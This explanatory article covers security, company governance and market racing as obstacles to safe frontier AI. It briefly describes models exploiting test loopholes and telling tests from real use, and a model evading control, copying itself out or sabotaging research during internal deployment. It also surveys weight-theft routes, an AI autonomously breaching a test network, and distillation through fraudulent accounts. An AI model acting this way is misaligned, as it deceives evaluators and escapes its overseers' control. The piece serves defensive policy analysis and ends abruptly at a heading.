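# Security, company structure and market competition as obstacles to developing very capable AI safely

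## What the three obstacles are

A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) may know that its newest model is dangerous, know roughly what to do about it, and still not do it. Writers on AI safety and governance usually name three obstacles: security, company structure and market competition. Thieves may take the model, in which case the company's own restraint does little to prevent harm. The company may have nobody with the power to call a halt, or the people with that power may answer to others who want to go on. A competitor may release a similar model while the company waits. These obstacles matter most for the most capable general-purpose models, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer.

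### How a developer makes and uses a model

The leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different numerical strengths, called weights. Training means running many examples through the network and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce errors in its output. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides development into stages. Developers gather and clean the data, then pre-train the model on it, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that a program can check. Computing power (often just "compute") is a large part of the expense. Developing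 a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year, as they have since 2020, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

A model's weights are a file of numbers that is slow and expensive to produce but quick to copy. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights on machines they control and sell access over the internet, which lets them put filters around the model, monitor how customers use it, and close the accounts of people who abuse it. These safeguards are not part of the weights, so a copy doesn't include them. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. The effect of this training is in the weights, but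 a person who has them can remove it with further training.

Before release, staff and sometimes outsiders test the model for dangerous abilities. The results are rarely clear. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. In 2025 several developers had not shown that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, but added safeguards because they could not rule it out.

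A model is useful to its developer before it is released to customers or the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term internal deployment for the use of AI systems inside the companies that develop them, and found that governance of it appeared to be absent. An important case is automated AI research, in which models do part of the work of designing, programming and testing their successors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models in this way, with little outside oversight. California's SB 53 (2025) now provides some oversight by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are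 confidential, so the public learns little from them directly.

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Because that level keeps rising, lawmakers have defined "frontier" by the computing power used in training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10^25 calculations under European Union law and 10^26 in California and New York. In late November, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) put Anthropic and OpenAI almost level as the two leaders. An August 2026 survey by the Chinese trade outlet TMTPost, *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("Four powerholders, four fates"), also counted Google and xAI, which has merged with SpaceX, among the American leaders. The main developers outside the United States are Chinese, including DeepSeek.

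### An example: a repair that needs six months

Suppose a frontier developer has just finished training a model. Tests suggest that it could give people with no background in biology real help in making a dangerous pathogen, and a modest effort is enough to bypass the safeguards against this. The engineers know how to fix the safeguards, but the work will take six months, and the nearest rival seems to be about four months behind. Everyone who has seen the test results agrees that the developer should not release the model to customers until the fix is complete.

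Someone could steal the model before the company finishes repairing it, because the weights stay on the company's servers during the repair. The risk depends largely on how strong an attacker the company can keep out, which the research organisation RAND grades on a five-step scale.

The head of safety may only be able to recommend waiting. The chief executive can order it, but the board can replace the chief executive, and the shareholders can replace the board.

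If a company waits while it repairs its model's safeguards, a rival may have a comparable model on sale by the fifth month, perhaps with safeguards no better than the ones being repaired. In that case, the company will have lost customers, and possibly investors and staff, and the public will face much the same danger that the company waited to prevent.

### What counts as an obstacle

An obstacle here is a reason why a developer does not take precautions it knows are needed. One way to identify the obstacle in a given case is to imagine one circumstance being different and ask whether the decision would have changed. Competition was an obstacle if the same managers, with the same test results, would have waited if their rival had been two years behind. The company's structure was an obstacle if the company would have waited if the head of safety had made the final decision.

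Security fits the definition less neatly, because the company in the example could choose to wait and still have the model stolen. Its caution would then fail even though nobody had rejected it. But being cautious with an unrepaired model includes guarding it, and a developer may know how much protection that takes and decline to pay for it. The prospect of theft also weakens the case for waiting, since a company has less reason to give up six months of sales if it expects a foreign intelligence service to have the model by spring.

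These obstacles are separate from the technical problem of alignment. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and they note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. If the engineers in the example did not know how to repair the model, better security and a stronger board would only give them more time to find out. Solving alignment completely would not remove the obstacles either. A company could know how to align a model and skip the work because it takes six months, and a thief could use a perfectly obedient model for an attack.

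Misuse by customers is also separate from these obstacles. If a fraudster gets a chatbot to write scam messages, the developer can respond with filters, identity checks and account closures. An obstacle arises earlier, when the developer knows its filters are inadequate but something keeps it from fixing them before selling the product.

The word "knows" is the weak point in the definition. Managers who release early seldom admit to ignoring a danger. They are more likely to call the tests inconclusive, and they may well be right, because the tests are hard to interpret. An honest disagreement about the size of a risk is not an obstacle. But haste and money can affect what people believe. A company in a hurry may run fewer tests or interpret doubtful results generously, and so miss something it could easily have found out. It seems right to count such cases as obstacles too, though outsiders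 will have trouble proving them.

### Catastrophic risk and safety frameworks

The State of California gives "catastrophic risk" a precise meaning in SB 53. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

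- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers developing, storing, using and deploying a model, so the model in the six-month example can pose a catastrophic risk even while stored on a server. Many writers on AI have far larger disasters in mind, up to human extinction, so 50 casualties would be a very low threshold for them.

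A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Much of it usually consists of if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated level of capability. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI committed to halt further development at its "Critical" level until safeguards and security controls met a matching standard. Meta committed not to release models at its "High" level and to stop development at "Critical". Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, most without a legal duty to do so. California's law now requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it. The managers in the example can therefore look up what their company promised to do. How the company divides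 power partly determines whether anybody can hold it to those promises.

### Shares, directors and public benefit

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally gives its holder part of any profits the company pays out and a vote in electing directors. A company can issue some shares with ten votes each and others with one vote or none, which can let a founder control the company while owning a small part of it. The directors form the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive.

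Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, the board of such a company generally has the power and duty to make business decisions, though some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent. So the shareholders in the example could not normally order a release themselves, but they could elect directors who would.

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of loyalty, which forbids them from putting their own interests first, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Open Casebook's *Introduction to Fiduciary Duties* (2024) stresses that the decision must be informed but need not be correct, so directors who study the matter and act in good faith can make a bad decision without breaching the duty of care.

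That gives a board a good deal of room to wait six months, but it is less clear whose interests can justify the wait. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only if doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to a law firm's note, Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). The board could point to the lawsuits and ruined reputation that would follow a disaster. Its case would be weaker if it accepted a loss for stockholders purely to protect other people.

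A public benefit corporation, the form that both OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen, loosens this restriction. Delaware Code's *Public benefit corporation defined; contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024) describes it as a for-profit corporation intended to produce a public benefit and to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner. Section 365 of the code requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. The directors do not have to put the public first, so the board in the example could wait for the public's sake, but it could probably also weigh these interests and decide to release. Section 365 adds that directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so the people at risk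 from the model have no claim on that ground. It is still fairly unclear how strictly courts will enforce the duty to balance. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, but its Court of Chancery first ruled on these directors' duties on July 29, 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Greecher, Griffin-Stanco and colleagues, 2026).

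### Who pays for haste

An external cost is harm that a decision does to people other than those who make it. Such costs can set a company's interest against everyone else's. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model now instead of in six months earns the company an extra $4 billion but brings a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so early release is $6 billion worse than waiting when everyone is counted. But the company does not have $1 trillion. If the courts could take at most $100 billion from it, its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it can expect to be $3 billion better off by releasing early.

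Legal liability can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain how well this will work for AI, because victims may be unable to trace a harm to a particular design choice and because developers, application builders and users share the responsibility.

External costs would exist even with only one developer, but rivals can create a race, a contest in which the reward for being first is large enough to tempt developers to take less care so they can move faster. A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of its nearest rival, in time or in performance. In the example, the lead is four months and the repair takes six. With a lead of a year, the same company could finish the repair and still be first to market. Poor security makes competition worse, partly because a theft that gave a rival the weights could eliminate the lead overnight.

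A company that waits might stop using the model entirely, or it might withhold the model from customers but keep using it for its own research, where it could help to build the next model and protect the company's lead. The second option would set the company back much less. If the model is dangerous because it helps amateur biologists, this compromise may be reasonable, provided that the staff are trustworthy and the weights are secure. It is much more worrying if tests suggest that the model evades control, since the model would then spend six months working on the company's code and perhaps on its own successor. California requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use.

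## What it means for model weights to be secure

Calling model weights "secure" means little without specifying which attackers they are secure against. Sensible passwords and a locked server room will usually stop a hobbyist, but they won't stop an intelligence service with a large staff and years to spend. If a developer keeps an unrepaired model on its servers for six months, the risk that someone steals the weights in that time depends on who might try.

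*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) uses two matching scales to describe how secure model weights are. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) grades attacks by the skill, money, staff, infrastructure and existing access behind them. Security level (SL1 to SL5) grades defences by the strongest operational capacity they are likely to defeat. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists.

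| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it typically requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products, multifactor login, records of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
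| SL3 | OC3: leading criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | OC4: the standard operations of leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, encryption during use, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
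| SL5 | OC5: the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, only internal or extremely reliable suppliers, eight independent layers |

Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it. States appear in two rows because RAND grades operations, not organisations. A leading cyber power can mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful of operations that matter most to it. RAND says an SL4 system can "likely" stop its attackers, but is more tentative about an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers.

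The scale covers the theft, copying and imitation of weights, but not sabotage that alters a model without taking it. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, since guarding one copy of a published file achieves nothing. RAND also mostly assumed that the attacker would be a foreign state working in secret. A company whose own government is willing to run such operations at home would find its weights harder to protect than the table suggests.

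### Many routes to one file

RAND's researchers listed 38 routes by which an attacker might get closer to the weights, in nine groups. Four belong to ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing genuine passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that checks credentials, and bypassing that system, for example through a forgotten, poorly guarded copy. The other five are physical entry, compromised suppliers, recruiting or coercing people, eavesdropping and other unusual access to data or networks, and attacks specific to AI systems.

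The experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each route would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company. RAND then generally assigned each protection to the lowest security level meant to stop a class of attacker for whom the route it blocks scored above 1. Eight routes were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, so a company can reach SL3 without blocking any of those eight.

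An attacker needs only one route that works. Suppose, with invented figures, that the main store of weights has four independent layers of protection and that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each. The chance of getting through all four is one in 10,000. Now suppose an engineer left a second copy on an old test server behind a single layer of the same quality. The attacker's chance is now about one in ten, and a fifth layer on the main store would hardly change it. The weights are only as secure as the weakest route to them, which is why RAND warns that spending more on defending against one group of attacks does not make up for a gap in another. The layers also have to be independent, because four layers that one administrator's account can open amount to a single layer.

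The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 need but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Little public evidence exists to settle this, because states seldom reveal their best operations. Many of the national security experts said that the great majority of the operations they knew of had never become public. RAND presents its lists of measures as a rough guide for security teams, not as a standard that a company can meet.

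### The main protections

The simplest way to protect model weights is to keep fewer copies of them. A developer may need a model for training, research, internal use, sale over the internet, and sometimes installation on another organisation's machines, and each use can produce more copies. At SL3 the developer gathers the copies into a few centrally managed places and keeps them on machines used for nothing else.

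Cutting the number of people with access is more contentious. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the harm to research. Part of the disagreement goes away if staff can use the model through software that doesn't give them access to the weights file, because a researcher can ask the model 10,000 questions without being able to copy it.

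Encryption protects model weights on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them before using them, and whoever controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping the weights encrypted until they reach a protected part of the processor, which blocks other software on the machine from reading them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. Nearly two years later, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) still found gaps in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, the isolation depends on a separate processor, and the makers of such chips do not promise protection against someone who can physically attack the hardware. In *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), leaders from industry,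 government and civil society ranked the field's most important needs, placing confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

The remaining protections are similar to those used in a bank vault or an embassy. Companies check the backgrounds of staff, and at SL4 they occasionally test employees' integrity. Guards control the data centre, search it for unauthorised devices and, at the highest level, ensure that everyone inside is supervised. Buyers check where hardware and software come from. At SL3, RAND recommends that the company monitor its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

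### Size as a protection

A frontier model takes up terabytes, and a file that large takes time to send. A developer can exploit this by installing equipment that caps how much data leaves the network. Suppose the weights occupy two terabytes and the cap is 10 megabits a second. Two terabytes is 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so sending it takes

1.6 × 10^13 bits ÷ 10^7 bits per second = 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 18 days.

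Transferring the weights at 100 megabits a second takes about two days. For the transfer to take a year, the developer would have to cap the rate at roughly half a megabit a second.

These figures are rough. A smaller file would take less time to steal, while ordinary traffic would use up some of the allowance and slow the theft. The cap also has to cover every connection, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device. An 18-day transfer helps only if the security team notices the theft in time to stop it. Thiergart and colleagues want a cap low enough to prevent the theft "even if attempts go undetected", which probably means one much stricter than 10 megabits a second for a model of this size.

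Thiergart and colleagues note that a strict cap on outgoing data is practical only if the weights are far larger than the output that has to leave for legitimate reasons. At six bytes a word, a cap of 10 megabits per second allows about 200,000 words of text per second. That may be plenty for a research staff, but a popular public service could need much more, and video would use up the allowance quickly. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure too. Some called it extremely useful and easy to live with, while others called it ineffective and ruinous to normal work. The cap also protects only large files, so an engineer could still memorize the outline of a new training method and leave with it.

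### A draft standard for the highest level

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". Its list of security measures for that level included equipment that nobody had yet developed. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the list into something a developer could build. Engineers from frontier developers, government security specialists and data-centre companies take part, and the project published the first draft of its standard, version 0.1, in March 2026.

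Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker in more detail than RAND did. They imagine an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a state's infrastructure and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft extends protection beyond weights to research and software that could help a rival state build a similar model, and it covers tampering and disruption as well as theft. They treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems, or to sabotage research, as another kind of insider threat, but leave measures aimed specifically at it to later versions.

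The design keeps the weights in inner "enclaves", each inside a single building, where only approved and digitally signed code can run and hardware limits how much data can leave. A wider research network surrounds the enclaves. It may span several sites but has no connection to the outside world, so customers on the internet cannot use a model in it. The design suits a developer whose most valuable model works mainly on internal research. Thiergart and colleagues name a developer close to fully automating AI research as a primary case. They expect such a model to earn more through research than through customers, and to be an unusually tempting target for states.

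The task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, and its draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. The aim is for a developer to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and the project isn't asking developers to work under these restrictions today. The first draft concentrates on preparations that take years, because a decision in 2028 would come too late for them. Builders have to put shielding against stray radio signals into the walls, chip designers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, and companies need time to hire and vet the people who will have access. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* considers it unlikely that, on the default path, SL5 will arrive before automated AI research does.

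The designers are most doubtful that companies can handle vetting alone. The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, with repeat checks every 18 months at the lowest and every 13 months at the highest. Staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the American government's own. But a private employer can consult only the sources the law allows, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legislation. Government cooperation could also give them access to better encryption devices and trusted chip suppliers. For now, the draft has the company's own security chief certify the finished building, and its designers ask whether that gives meaningful assurance.

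Others want a much larger role for government. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, and that a suitable data centre is unlikely without American government support. The essay proposes government-owned centres costing tens of billions of dollars. Gekker and colleagues likewise conclude that threats from states exceed what any single company can handle. Three of them work for the security company Irregular, which disclosed that it could profit from the public-private partnerships they recommend. But RAND had already written that a full set of SL5 measures would probably need help from the national security community.

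Besides the expense of construction, the draft could severely restrict how developers train models. Developers may want to train one model across several data centres, which requires moving huge quantities of data between them. Under the draft, data transfers above the cap must travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make such training infeasible, and they are asking for better ideas.

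### Employees, contractors and cloud providers

Insiders, people who misuse their legitimate access, fit awkwardly into RAND's scale. RAND puts them in OC3 beside famous criminal groups, but the two have little in common except that defending against either costs about the same, and the measures only partly overlap. A developer with excellent defences against criminals but almost none against its own staff would, by definition, not have reached SL3. SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a company's claim to have reached SL2 doesn't imply any protection against its own employees.

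The employee may also be working for a foreign intelligence service. A systems engineer recruited this way combines an insider's access with a state's patience and money, so protection designed for a lone disgruntled worker may fail. The draft SL5 standard therefore treats any one person as someone who might be compromised. It requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least two to be present in any room where someone can reach protected material. These rules stop an insider who acts alone, but not necessarily two who cooperate.

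A contractor can do the same damage as an employee, but another firm hires the contractor and may also do the vetting. At SL3, RAND expects suppliers' security to match the developer's. Thiergart and colleagues propose using contracts to extend the security requirements to subcontractors, and having a fully cleared person escort every visiting technician. If a developer at SL3 gives a contractor at SL1 enough access to copy the weights, the weights are for practical purposes at SL1, because an amateur who gets into the contractor's systems may be able to copy them too.

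Renting computers from a cloud provider can raise or lower a developer's security level. A small developer gets guarded buildings and well-maintained systems from a large provider that it couldn't afford alone, and RAND recommends relying on them at SL1. At higher levels, the provider's staff become a risk because they control the machines. Confidential computing could let a developer use those machines without trusting the provider. But Thiergart and colleagues found that current chips are exposed to physical attack, and this weakness matters most when a provider hosts the weights, since its technicians can open the cabinets. Until the hardware improves, the provider's buildings and staff limit how secure the weights can be.

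### A criminal with a strong AI model

An ordinary professional criminal belongs in OC2, but it is less clear where the same criminal belongs with a model that can do the work of a skilled hacking team. The best recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 a model got through a small, weakly defended network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for the institute's hardest network so far, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol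 never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

The conditions favoured the attacker. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. SL3 requires continuous monitoring, so the result does not show that a model could defeat an SL3 system. Results on real software and hardware were less one-sided. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the challenges graded "Hard", compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top grade, "Elite".

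Criminals have so far used AI in less remarkable ways. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, often with cheap open-weight models. The attacks exploited only known weaknesses. Criminals can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so the capability of these models matters. In August the best of them were about seven months behind the leading closed models on AISI's easier network, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If a similar lag applied to the harder network, criminals could have a comparable model during 2027. But AISI has cautioned that past gaps do not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability.

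RAND's ranking partly allows for this, because it defines the classes by capacity and offers "amateur" or "crime syndicate" only as examples. A criminal who acquires a stronger capacity moves up a class. But each class is also supposed to have all the capacities of the classes below it, which was a fair simplification when skill, money and staff tended to come together. A criminal with a strong model might match an intelligence agency at finding flaws in software and still have nobody to send into a data centre, no agent to place on the staff and no hold over a supplier. Such a person is perhaps OC4 for some of the nine groups of attack and OC2 for the others, so a single rank can't describe them. A strong model combined with an unhappy employee is more worrying still, because the employee already has access that the model can't provide.

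Cheap attempts cause a separate problem because an attacker can make many of them. RAND's scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, and its researchers noted that repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one will. Suppose each attempt on a developer has a 2% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. At $168 each, those attempts would cost $16,800, whereas a team of human experts could rarely afford to try 100 times. Real attempts are not independent, since a defender who detects an early one can block the rest.

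The lists of measures have become outdated faster than the definitions of the levels. RAND defined SL3 as the level that stops OC3 attackers, then listed the measures experts in 2024 thought this would require. A company that implemented every measure that year and has changed nothing since may no longer be at SL3.

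## What can be taken from a developer, and what a thief would gain

A developer can guard its weights well and still lose much of what makes its model valuable. A rival might learn the methods behind the model from a talkative engineer, or train its own model on the answers that customers receive. Some developers publish the weights themselves. A capability can spread from a developer in at least five ways:

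| How it spreads | What the taker gets | What else the taker needs | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The working model, to run and alter | Computers to run it and engineers to set it up | No, once the taker has made copies |
| Leaked algorithmic insights | Methods for building better models, perhaps for several generations | Computing power, data and skilled researchers | No, though the methods lose value as others discover or improve on them |
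| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities, in a model of the taker's own | A model to train, computers, and a great many answers | Only partly, because closing accounts stops further copying but doesn't recover the answers |
| Unauthorised use of a running model | Answers and finished work, while access lasts | A working account or another way in | The access can end, but the taker keeps the work |
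| Deliberate release of weights | The working model, for anyone who downloads it | Computers to run it | No |

Unauthorised use and distillation often begin with an account that breaks the developer's rules, but only distillation gives the taker a model to keep. A programmer who loses access keeps the software the model wrote but has to find another model for the next job, while a distiller still has one that can do part of the work. Some companies may have done both. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese developer MiniMax trained a model on answers from Anthropic's Claude models and also used Anthropic's programming tool for its own software work.

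### Secrets small enough to say aloud

RAND followed its work on weights with a study of research secrets, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may concern how to design and train a network, refine a trained model, or run a finished model more cheaply. The definition excludes weights, raw data and anything already public.

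These methods are very valuable because they save computing power. For language models from 2012 to 2023, improved methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power as one with current methods. The estimate doesn't show whether this pace has continued since 2023.

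A stolen insight is useful only to someone who can act on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which refines a model by rewarding answers that people prefer. A thief who learned the technique before publication would not have obtained a model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. A criminal gang without a data centre could have done little with it except sell it to someone who had one.

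Twenty experts in AI and security contributed to the study, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They judged whether each kind of attack was feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and whether the defences could stop it. The researchers converted these yes-or-no judgements into five-point scores and adjusted the draft security levels where attack and defence seemed badly matched. A high score therefore means that many of the experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it was likely to succeed.

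The study lists 44 routes to a developer's insights. Most come from RAND's earlier list of 38 routes to model weights, and six are new:

- drawing secrets out of employees in conversation;
- getting them from former employees;
- watching or listening from outside the building;
- watching or listening from inside it;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives secrets away.

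All but the last depend on people or on what someone can see and hear. A cap on outgoing data does little to stop them, because an engineer can explain a good idea in a minute. Participants thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The experts rated spying through human contacts as the most urgent kind of threat, a category in which they included employees who don't intend to betray anyone but say too much at a conference.

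The experts considered some attacks feasible for amateurs, such as using an exposed password, exploiting a badly configured system, or tampering with the free software that AI researchers build on. These attacks succeed mainly because the defender has made a mistake.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets among groups so that few people know all of them. Suppose a developer has 300 researchers and ten important secrets. A spy who recruits one researcher can get all ten secrets if everyone knows everything, but only one if ten separate groups of 30 each hold one secret. Compartments also reduce the number of laptops, documents and meetings from which a given secret can leak.

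Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for the same classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. Each level adds to the corresponding protections for weights. ISL1 adds little beyond better monitoring of computers and networks. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At ISL3, the company sets up formal compartments, with membership lists, labelled documents and separate confidentiality agreements, and starts a programme to detect insider threats. At ISL4, encryption and the operating system separate the compartments, so that even an administrator in one cannot read files in another, and the company restricts foreign travel and reviews what staff publish. At ISL5, nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work on their secrets from home, and some staff may have to live on site.

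A developer can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. It could keep its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thought the weights were the more likely target. The higher insight levels hinder research, because good ideas often come from combining work in different areas, which strict compartments prevent. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures were burdensome but might be necessary. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption. Compartments could also reduce safety, because employees can't object to a dangerous project they don't know exists.

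### Learning from a model's answers

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks, records the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it to a competitor's model can save much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. The copier never sees the original weights and uses only answers that the competitor provides to its customers, so limits on outgoing data don't help much.

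In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Others asked it to grade answers, and a copier can use such grades as rewards when training its own model. When Anthropic released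 a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Just Security reported that OpenAI made a similar complaint to a House committee that month, saying DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. Moonshot, for example, had drawn heavily on Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

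There is good reason to believe that the copying happened, since Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers and other American companies saw the same actors on their own systems. It is less certain how much the copying helped. If the average answer was 1,000 words long, DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude came to about 150 million words and MiniMax's to 13 billion. Developers pre-train large models on trillions of words, so these answers could not have replaced pre-training, but they could have been very valuable in post-training, which needs much less material. The true totals may be much larger, because Anthropic saw only the accounts it detected on its own service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give DeepSeek's own innovations part of the credit for its success. The advisory describes DeepSeek distilling Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not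 release that model until September 2025.

None of the three companies Anthropic accused had publicly responded when TechInformed covered the accusations. Others have disputed the word "theft", and Fortune (2026) described disagreement about where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The agencies call distillation a legitimate technique, but object to the fake accounts, broken terms of use and scale of the copying. American developers trained their models on a great deal of other people's writing, often without permission, which makes the moral complaint awkward but doesn't excuse the fraud.

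Distillation affects safety because the copier chooses what to copy. Anthropic expects that illicitly distilled models will usually lack the original's safeguards. That seems likely, because a company collecting examples of good programming has no particular reason to collect refusals. The advisory recommends that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make the copied material less useful. Honest customers who ask many similar questions could also get worse answers as a result.

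### Publishing the weights on purpose

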